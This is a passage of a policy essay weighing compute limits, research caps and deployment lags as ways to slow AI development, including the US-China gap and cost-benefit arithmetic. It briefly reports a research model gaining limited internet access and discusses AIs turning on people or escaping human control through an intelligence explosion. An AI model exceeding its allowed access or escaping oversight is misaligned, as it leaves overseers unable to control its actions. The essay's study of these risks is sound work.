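The arithmetic so far assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast with fewer chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithms would improve more slowly. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks (in human working time) that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The research group METR found that this horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

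In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Efficiency improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute spent on experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other.

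Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. One common slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families. That fits the theory, but the test covered only two families, and the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models.

The truth probably lies between these two extreme assumptions. The table shows how far behind schedule each policy would leave developers after three years.

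| Policy in force for three years | Compute left, compared with no policy | Delay if algorithms keep their pace | Delay if algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware progress halved | 55% | 3 months | 4 months |
| Hardware progress stopped | 30% | 5 months | 9 months |
| Chip production held at 70% of recent sales | 14% | 9 months | 14 months |

The last row is based on the growth of the world's stock of AI compute in 2025, when it tripled, so about two thirds of it was new. If factories could sell only 70% of their 2025 volume each year, the stock would grow from 100 units to 240 in three years. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock would instead reach about 1,760.

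All three rows assume that the leading developers lose the same proportion of compute as everyone else. In practice they would probably outbid other buyers, which would shorten the delay. A cap that mostly reduces compute for scientists and small firms therefore harms those groups a lot while causing little delay.

Slowing hardware progress would delay developers more if their spending grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that data centres and other projects take longer to build as they get bigger, which will hold back the growth of compute even without a policy. If spending grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, a three-year freeze on hardware progress would delay developers by 7 to 18 months instead of 5 to 9.

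### What past discoveries needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, looked for direct evidence by listing 36 training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

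Many of the improvements needed very little computation. Developing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took eight 2016 chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. A quarter of the improvements used almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed large clusters for testing.

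Barnett then tested how many of the 36 improvements could have been made under a compute cap. One cap equaled the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the other allowed only eight H100s. Each would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

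The study probably understates how much compute discovery takes, because it counts only published experiments and leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and everything companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully. The study also doesn't weight the improvements by value, so the half that survived could have been worth much more or less than the half that didn't.

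The compute used for a typical discovery is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median discovery would need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels could slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that new algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones, so caps could also slow progress by limiting developers to smaller models, which gain less from a better method.

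A limit on chips would do least if AI systems could improve themselves through software alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI systems could become extremely powerful on a constant stock of chips, by finding better algorithms, which make them better researchers, and so on. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that experiments need compute and that extra researchers don't help. If those assumptions are wrong, slower hardware would delay the start of the feedback loop but do little to slow it once it began.

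### A 15% cap and a 60-day wait

Limits on what AI companies do with their chips act faster. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on capabilities research to delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year, though they call this a rough estimate. The intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves its successors so quickly that progress runs far ahead of human control.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar number. In their invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so the 15% cap cuts that research to less than a quarter of its former size. But the company keeps buying chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). At those rates, and with chips improving 49% a year, 15% of a company's compute would equal its old research budget after 10 to 12 months. The cap therefore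 sets research compute back by roughly a year and then lets it grow at the old rate. A company whose compute grew more slowly would face a longer delay.

The estimate also depends on honest reporting. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that a determined cheater could defeat their basic auditing method. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points, a company could secretly use 21% of its compute for capabilities research, which would shorten the delay by two or three months.

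Waiting periods produce less delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI development to simulate a 60-day wait, the shortest that Dario Amodei has proposed. In their simulation, that wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

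A longer lag would do more. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Two members of the AI Futures Project think a cap on research compute is as good as a lag or slightly better (elifland and romeo 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*). They would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run.

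### How far behind is China?

Chinese developers have worked under a hardware limit since October 2022, so their lag is the best real evidence of how much delay such a limit causes. Epoch AI has compared the best American and Chinese models since 2023 on a combined score from many tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports DeepSeek's own published estimate. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) is the latest assessment.

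Other sources compare test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) covers Stanford's annual AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence. The state newspaper China Daily gives its account in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

| Source | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
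| DeepSeek, reported by CFR | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| Stanford, reported by Caixin Global | April 2026 | 2.7% in score |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% in score |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% in score |

Chinese models look closer to the US frontier when the gap is measured in percentage scores than in months, partly because the best models all score near the top of many tests. The gap also depends on which US model is used for comparison. On the tests its developer published, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A lag of six to nine months seems the best guess for late 2026.

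### How much of the lag comes from chips?

Nobody knows how far behind China would be without the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls took effect. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that China was once as much as five years behind and is now a few months behind, so the controls evidently didn't stop it from catching up. Ahmed attributes China's current risk of falling further behind to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

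An estimate of the chip effect can start from the US advantage in compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, published by Forethought) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so Parrack thinks this advantage makes the US lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally good models.

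If that ratio had held since early 2023 and nothing had offset it, a Chinese lab would have lost nearly six months of progress every year and would now be almost two years further behind. The largest gap Epoch AI has measured is 14 months, and the average is seven. The ratio is current and may have been smaller in 2023, but something has probably offset much of the delay the controls caused.

Smuggling explains only a little of this. The $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reportedly entered China illegally in 2025 would be about 16,000 chips, or some 37,000 H100-equivalents. That adds roughly 3% to a ninth of the US total, which is about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. Even the $2.5 billion scheme that US prosecutors alleged in 2026 would have added only about 7%. Undetected smuggling could be much larger.

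Renting chips abroad has probably helped more, at least for the largest Chinese companies, which have been the main customers of some big data centres in Malaysia. The US rule of November 2026 is meant to end this. If the lag grows well beyond nine months over the next year or two, that would suggest offshore chips had been making up for much of the shortage.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls will largely fail because Chinese labs adapt, citing DeepSeek's cheap and highly capable models. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* treats DeepSeek as an example of the ordinary trend of threefold yearly gains in training efficiency from better methods and data. American labs benefit from the same trend and have more chips to use the methods on, so efficiency helps Chinese labs reach last year's frontier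 cheaply but doesn't by itself close the gap.

Copying may be the most important difference between export controls and a worldwide limit. Parrack warns that China could wipe out much or all of the US lead overnight by distilling American models, stealing them or learning their developers' secrets. A lab that can copy a leader needs far fewer experiments of its own. Under a worldwide limit, labs would have no unrestricted leader to copy, so the limit should cause a longer delay than the export controls have.

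### Can one country slow down alone?

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

Parrack is more optimistic because he thinks the American advantage lies more in chips than in a lead of a few months. By his figures, a US lab could match its Chinese rival's speed with less than a third of its research compute and use the rest for safety and security. Larsen and Dean's cap would cut research compute slightly more than that, leaving their example company with 23% of its former amount. The company would advance about 10% more slowly than its Chinese rival and lose roughly a month a year.

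Parrack also calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China. This subtracts the matching effort only once. If four US labs each matched China's research, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

He considers three objections. China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If three or four Chinese labs of equal size merged, they would match the largest US lab, and the 1.9-fold speed advantage would disappear. Export controls, on which the nine-to-one ratio depends, might fail while the US was slowing down. And the US might lose its lead by accident, which is a real danger because estimates of that lead range from three to nine months. A US government could reduce the last risk by slowing down in small steps, but the other two would depend partly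 on Beijing.

### Chips and methods in storage

AI capabilities can jump when a pause ends. Suppose governments ban large training runs for a year, while companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. When the ban ends, a developer could start a run with nearly 16 times the effective compute of the last run before the ban. The potential that builds up during a pause is called an overhang. Leicht thinks stopping AI progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder.

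Slower hardware progress creates much less of an overhang, because developers keep training the largest models their chips allow and have no spare chips when the limit ends. Factories would have to make new ones, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so regulators would have time to see the increase coming.

Some potential for faster progress would still build up. Designers could have better chips ready if the law banned only their sale, and AI companies could save money to buy many chips later. Scarce chips would also push researchers towards more efficient methods, which they would use at once on the chips they had. But if those methods help large models most, the full benefit would come only when chips became plentiful again.

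A cap on research compute leaves a worse overhang, because a company that had moved its chips to serving customers could move them back in days, raising capabilities research from 15% to 64% of its compute. Forethought raised a similar objection to Plan A's large stock of chips. Combining a cap on research with a limit on chip production would reduce the danger but raise prices for everyone else.

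Thompson uses the word differently, to mean the gap between what models can do and what customers have learned to do with them. Slower progress of any kind would shrink that gap by giving users time to catch up.

### What researchers would do with the time

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes restraint as one of three things that safe AI development needs (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). The others are progress on safety itself and the ability to judge how risky a system is. Delay would be valuable mainly if it gave those two time to improve. Parrack adds that protection against spies also needs time to improve, since AI companies are not on track to keep out a foreign government.

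The timing of the delay also matters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses do not maximise the time spent in the most critical range of AI abilities, and favours limits on research compute that adjust to conditions. A freeze on hardware progress is poorly suited to maximising that time because it yields a month or two of delay in its first year and more later. It would therefore do little for anyone who expects the dangerous period to begin in 2027 or 2028.

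Delay can even add risk. Gan distinguishes the risk created by each advance in ability from the risk that builds up every month a powerful model is in use. Slower progress doesn't change the first and increases the second, unless researchers learn enough about safety in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a company spends 5% of its compute on safety research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving some compute from customers to safety early on cuts that to 51% without delaying any model. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Rules that also slow capabilities research lower the chance by less than one additional percentage point. These numbers come from assumed risks, and slowing research looks better in the model when customers can give up more. Still, most of the benefit could come from how companies use their chips.

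In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the freed compute would go to customers and only a small part to safety. Other research, including safety, would still grow from 6% of all research compute to 37%. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A limit on chip production alone wouldn't guarantee safety researchers anything, and a company short of chips might cut safety work first.

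Companies' past behaviour gives reasons for both doubt and hope. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. But when a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

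Those are quick engineering fixes for a known problem. Supporters of a long slowdown want time to solve a much harder one, getting AI systems far smarter than people to do what people intend. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from a reliable solution, even with AI helping them. If Lifland is right, none of the three-year hardware limits in the table would provide enough time on its own.

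## Weigh the costs against the safety gain

A slowdown is worth its cost if the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss the catastrophe would cause, exceeds that cost. For example, if a slowdown costs 1% of one year's world output and a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of output, the slowdown breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.01/50, or 0.02 percentage points (1 in 5,000).

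A limit on chips might cost much less than 1% of output. In the earlier example, a cap at 70% of current sales wasted between $5.70 and $20.70 of every $100 buyers spent before the cap, depending on chip makers' margins. At late-2025 spending, that is $14 billion to $50 billion a year, or at most about 0.04% of world output. The break-even fall in risk is then less than 1 in 100,000 for each year of the cap. But these figures cover only the chip market and leave out the growth and medical progress that the cap would delay.

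### What a few months could buy

In a survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%, depending on the question (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). Nobody knows how quickly extra time would lower that chance, so the table below assumes that each well-used year of delay removes a tenth of the risk. It uses the shortest delay estimated earlier for a three-year freeze on hardware progress (5 months) and the longest for a three-year production cap (14 months).

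| Risk without a delay | Fall from 5 months, used well | Fall from 5 months, with a 1-in-10 chance of being used well | Fall from 14 months, used well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 points | 0.0004 points | 0.01 points |
| 1% | 0.04 points | 0.004 points | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 0.2 points | 0.02 points | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.2 points | 5.8 points |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% and doubts that anyone would use the time well gets a safety gain of 0.02 points, which barely justifies a cost of 1% of output. If the risk is 0.1%, even five well-used months would not justify that cost.

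A delay can also raise the risk. Forethought calculates that if Plan A's deal collapsed in 2033, the chips built up by then would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster, so a year of upheaval would take about two weeks. A freeze on hardware progress leaves a smaller stockpile, but some danger remains. If a badly used five-month delay added 0.03 percentage points to a 5% risk, the delay would need about a 1-in-8 chance of being used well to avoid raising the risk on average.

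### Growth that arrives later

If incomes doubled every year, a ten-month delay would have to cut the risk by 43 percentage points to be worth it, according to an earlier calculation that treated every dollar as equally valuable. Economists often use a formula in which the value of an extra dollar is instead proportional to c^−θ, where c is a person's yearly consumption and θ measures how fast the value falls as consumption rises. If θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If θ is 2, satisfaction approaches a ceiling, and a person who is already 100 times richer gains almost nothing from getting richer.

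Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Over 40 years, each year of life is then worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With these numbers, the break-even fall for the ten-month delay shrinks from 43 points to about 3 if θ is 1, and to 0.4 if θ is 2. A five-month delay needs a fall about half as large.

Jones's 2024 work on whether to accept a risk of extinction in return for much faster growth depends on the same assumption. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones finds that growth outweighs the risk only if θ is close to 1 or people expect AI to lengthen their lives a lot. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) set θ at 1.5 and assume that AI would raise growth to 30% a year. They conclude that a government acting for everyone's benefit should develop such AI only if the one-off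 risk of extinction is below 0.28%. They compare building it with never building it, so the figure can't be applied directly to a delay of a few months, which only postpones the growth.

### Paying for safety directly

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3% and cost Americans roughly 4% of GDP to fight. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual GDP per person.

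In the main case of Jones's model, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

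The recommended spending looks too high on the paper's own figures. Jones estimates that people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158%, more than twice as much. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the benefit with one year of spending, although the spending would last ten. With all ten years counted, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety at a 1% risk, or about $1.25 if one future generation counts as well, and about $2 at a 5% risk. So the case for heavy spending holds if the risk is several percent, as the surveyed researchers think, but not in Jones's main case.

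A chip measure's safety gain has to outweigh its costs, and the measure also has to be better than other uses of the money. A hardware freeze could be better than doing nothing and still be worse than paying for safety research or making AI companies do more of it.

### Waiting costs lives too

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most developed case against a long delay. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

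His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have on average about 40 years left. If AI medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they could expect to live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody. This is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below 33%.

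Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. He also models how long to wait if the risk falls over time, and finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. The best delay is longer if people discount the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. Waiting helps least when safety work is very slow, because the extra time achieves little, or very fast, because the risk soon disappears anyway.

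The timing of the delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest in the first weeks and months after researchers have the finished system to study, so he would reach that point quickly and pause there before releasing the system. A freeze on hardware progress instead mostly delays building the system. Its supporters can answer that scarce chips would also slow what happens afterward, and that companies racing one another may not pause at all.

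Bostrom's model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but about three times the actual number of deaths, since most people who die in a given year are old. At the actual rate, about 26 million people, or 0.3% of the world's population, would die in five months.

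| What a five-month delay costs | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1% of one year's world output | 0.02 points |
| 1% of output every year for ten years | 0.2 points |
| Five months of growth, if incomes would double every year | 0.2 points (θ = 2) to 1.6 points (θ = 1) |
| Deaths, if AI would have prevented a tenth of them | 0.03 points |
| Deaths, if AI would have prevented all of them | 0.3 points |
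| Deaths, at Bostrom's constant death rate | About 1 point |

*The rows on deaths treat every death as an equal loss. The last row assumes a low starting risk.*

If the risk is 5%, five well-used months lower it by about 0.2 percentage points. That outweighs the modest costs but not the loss of a medical revolution. If the risk is 50%, the reduction outweighs every cost in the table.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his analysis. Anyone who counts them will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay would only postpone them. The mathematician Olle Häggström disputes Bostrom's conclusion even for people now alive. Bostrom argues that older people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65 and calls the push to speed up "abhorrent" in present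 circumstances.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may see it as pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programs. A temporary pause could become permanent and deprive the world of AI's benefits.

### Plan A's supporters and their critics

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. Those estimates imply that the plan cuts the risk by at least 35 percentage points, which would justify giving up more than 17 years of world output. Even if limits on chips contributed only a hundredth of that reduction, or 0.35 points, they would justify the costs in most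 rows of the table. He also denies that the plan means less prosperity, telling Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers".

The financial costs may be small by comparison. Kokotajlo expects the equipment for checking data centres to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. Astral Codex Ten compares the rules with those for prescription drugs such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The blog guesses that the chip industry would go from being about as strictly regulated as the average US industry to being among the top 5%. It admits that the drug rules also cause missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages, which aren't reflected in the price of a pill.

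Many critics dispute the 50%, not the arithmetic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario very implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Ramez Naam expects steeply diminishing returns from AI research and sees controls on computing as a path to authoritarian government. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably close, but he agrees that anyone who thinks otherwise should oppose the plan.

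Maxwell Tabarrok objects instead that the delay would be useless. He asks what researchers could have learned about making today's models safe if they had paused in 2023, and points out that safety methods have improved alongside the models. If he is right, the chance that the delay is used well (the third column of the first table) is low. Thomas Larsen replied that Plan A would let AI reach the level of top human experts before pausing. That answers Tabarrok's point about 2023, but it doesn't support the case for a hardware freeze that starts now.

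A philosophical version of the doubt is that AI can destroy humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice. Governments already have other reasons to correct those failings, so they need to spend little on takeover scenarios. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out this argument step by step and presents the last step as debatable. Governments may have reasons to reduce carelessness but still not do it well enough.

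Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, doesn't know which side is right about superintelligence. He suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an engineered pandemic, and consider a slowdown only if enough of them appear. This would avoid the cost of a slowdown if the sceptics are right. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep such a bargain, since AI developers have already passed many supposed red lines. The plan would also suit a limit on how companies use chips better than a freeze on chip design, because a freeze delays AI by only a month or two in its first year.

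### What nuclear shutdowns cost

Government action to prevent a feared technological disaster has led to deaths in the past. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months. Power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil, and household electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated how many people died because they could no longer afford to keep warm.

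The researchers used monthly data from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014. Prices rose by 38% around Tokyo but only 15% in the Chugoku region, which had used little nuclear power. The government had to approve each increase, so prices jumped on different dates in different regions, and the researchers could compare regions before and after. Households cut their electricity use a month or two after an increase, with the largest cuts in winter. The researchers then measured how many more people died in very cold weather when electricity was expensive than when it was cheap.

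They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate would mean over 4,500 nationwide. By comparison, an earlier projection put cumulative deaths from the accident's radiation at 130.

The shutdown probably didn't cause all of these deaths. Okinawa had no nuclear power, and its prices still rose 14%, partly because oil was expensive. Some of the increase elsewhere would therefore have happened anyway, although Japan's own demand for imported gas may have added to it. But the estimate covers deaths from cold, not any from burning more coal and oil.

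The comparison with 130 deaths is also incomplete, because those deaths came from an accident that had already happened, while the shutdown's benefit was the chance of preventing another. A second accident might also have forced a mass evacuation, and officials have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the stress and disrupted care that followed the disaster. If those deaths are included, the shutdown would have had to stop about two more accidents like Fukushima in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused, which seems very unlikely.

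Germany reacted to the same accident by closing some reactors at once and setting closing dates for the rest. Economists from the University of California and Carnegie Mellon University estimated how power plants would have run without the closures. According to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* (2020), they found that burning more fossil fuel could have caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. Consumers paid higher prices and most electricity producers earned higher profits, much as chip makers could profit from a cap.

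World Nuclear News belongs to the nuclear industry's trade association, and the figure comes from an early version of the study. Supporters of the phase-out point out that German wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank, but that growth would have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. Their objection holds only if closing the reactors led Germany to build more wind and solar power than it otherwise would have.

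Both cases show how easily a government can overlook deaths that no one can trace to its decision. No individual death in Japan was recorded as caused by electricity prices, and deaths from a slower search for a cancer drug would be just as hard to identify. But a nuclear accident kills a limited number of people, while the catastrophe that supporters of a slowdown fear could kill everyone. If a limit on chips caused 4,500 deaths, it would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 1.8 million. Critics reasonably distrust arithmetic in which such a tiny probability can justify almost anything, and supporters should have to show that a measure lowers the risk at all.

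### Counting a poor person's dollar

A total in dollars doesn't show who bears the losses. Economists sometimes correct for this with income weights, which multiply each person's gain or loss by (C/c)^θ, where C is the consumption of a reference person, c is the consumption of the person affected, and θ is the same number as before. Suppose the reference person is an average American, who consumes about $56,000 a year. If θ is 1, a dollar lost by someone who lives on $2,500 a year counts as 56,000/2,500, or about $22. If θ is 2, it counts as about $500.

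In the earlier example where the US government auctions all the permits, the United States gains about $21 billion a year and poorer countries other than China lose $4.3 billion, a net gain of $16 billion across the two groups. With θ at 1 and a typical loser living on $2,500 a year, the loss counts as $96 billion, which is more than the American gain. The people who lose may be better off than that, since AI services mostly reach companies and richer households. But the weighted loss still exceeds the American gain if the typical loser consumes less than about $11,700 a year.

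A cost that is trivial for the world can be serious for one group. The same cap would waste about 0.01% of world output in a year if chips sold at cost. For someone who earns $2,500 a year and pays for an AI subscription, the price rise would take about 2.4% of income. If the risk is of losing 50 years of income, the cap would have to lower that risk by about 0.05 percentage points for this person to break even, about 200 times the reduction needed for the world as a whole.

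Weights also change the value of the lives a slowdown might save. If a life is valued at 180 times yearly consumption, the figure for someone who consumes $2,500 a year comes to $450,000, compared with $10 million for an American. Applying a weight of 22 to the poorer person's life makes the two count equally. It would be inconsistent to weight poor people's costs but not the value of their lives.

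Bostrom thinks extra concern for the worst off is a reason to hurry, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence, have more to gain, and are less able to wait. His argument depends on the benefits reaching them. If AI medicine went first to rich countries, poor people would take the same risk of extinction for a smaller and later benefit.

### People who pay without deciding

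A measure can pass the break-even test and still be unfair to those who bear its costs. Permit revenue could easily compensate poorer countries, as an earlier section showed, but only if the governments that collect it choose to share it. Poorer countries would also have little say under Plan A, because the big powers would settle disputes by bargaining. The AI Futures Project says it would welcome a better structure.

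A critic of Plan A raised another cost, a loss of privacy that prices would not reflect. Most AI computing under the plan would run where governments could monitor it. The plan would limit fully private computing, in which companies keep no record of users' questions, to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, less than 1% of what companies had sold by late 2025. The group says the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so this cost seems avoidable, but users in countries outside the negotiations would have little say in whether governments avoided it.

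In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democracies can't impose extreme costs on their citizens for the sake of people who may live far in the future. They think governments don't need to appeal to future people, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis for people alive today already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Governments can defend a slowdown in the same way, by stating its costs to living people and showing that those people gain more in safety than they lose.

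Opponents of a slowdown also have a consent problem. A few companies and two governments now decide how fast to build advanced AI, and everyone else shares the danger without having agreed to it. Kokotajlo calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone" and applies the phrase even to his own plan. Bostrom instead compares building advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, but surgeons ask for consent first, and nobody has asked the world's eight billion people for theirs.
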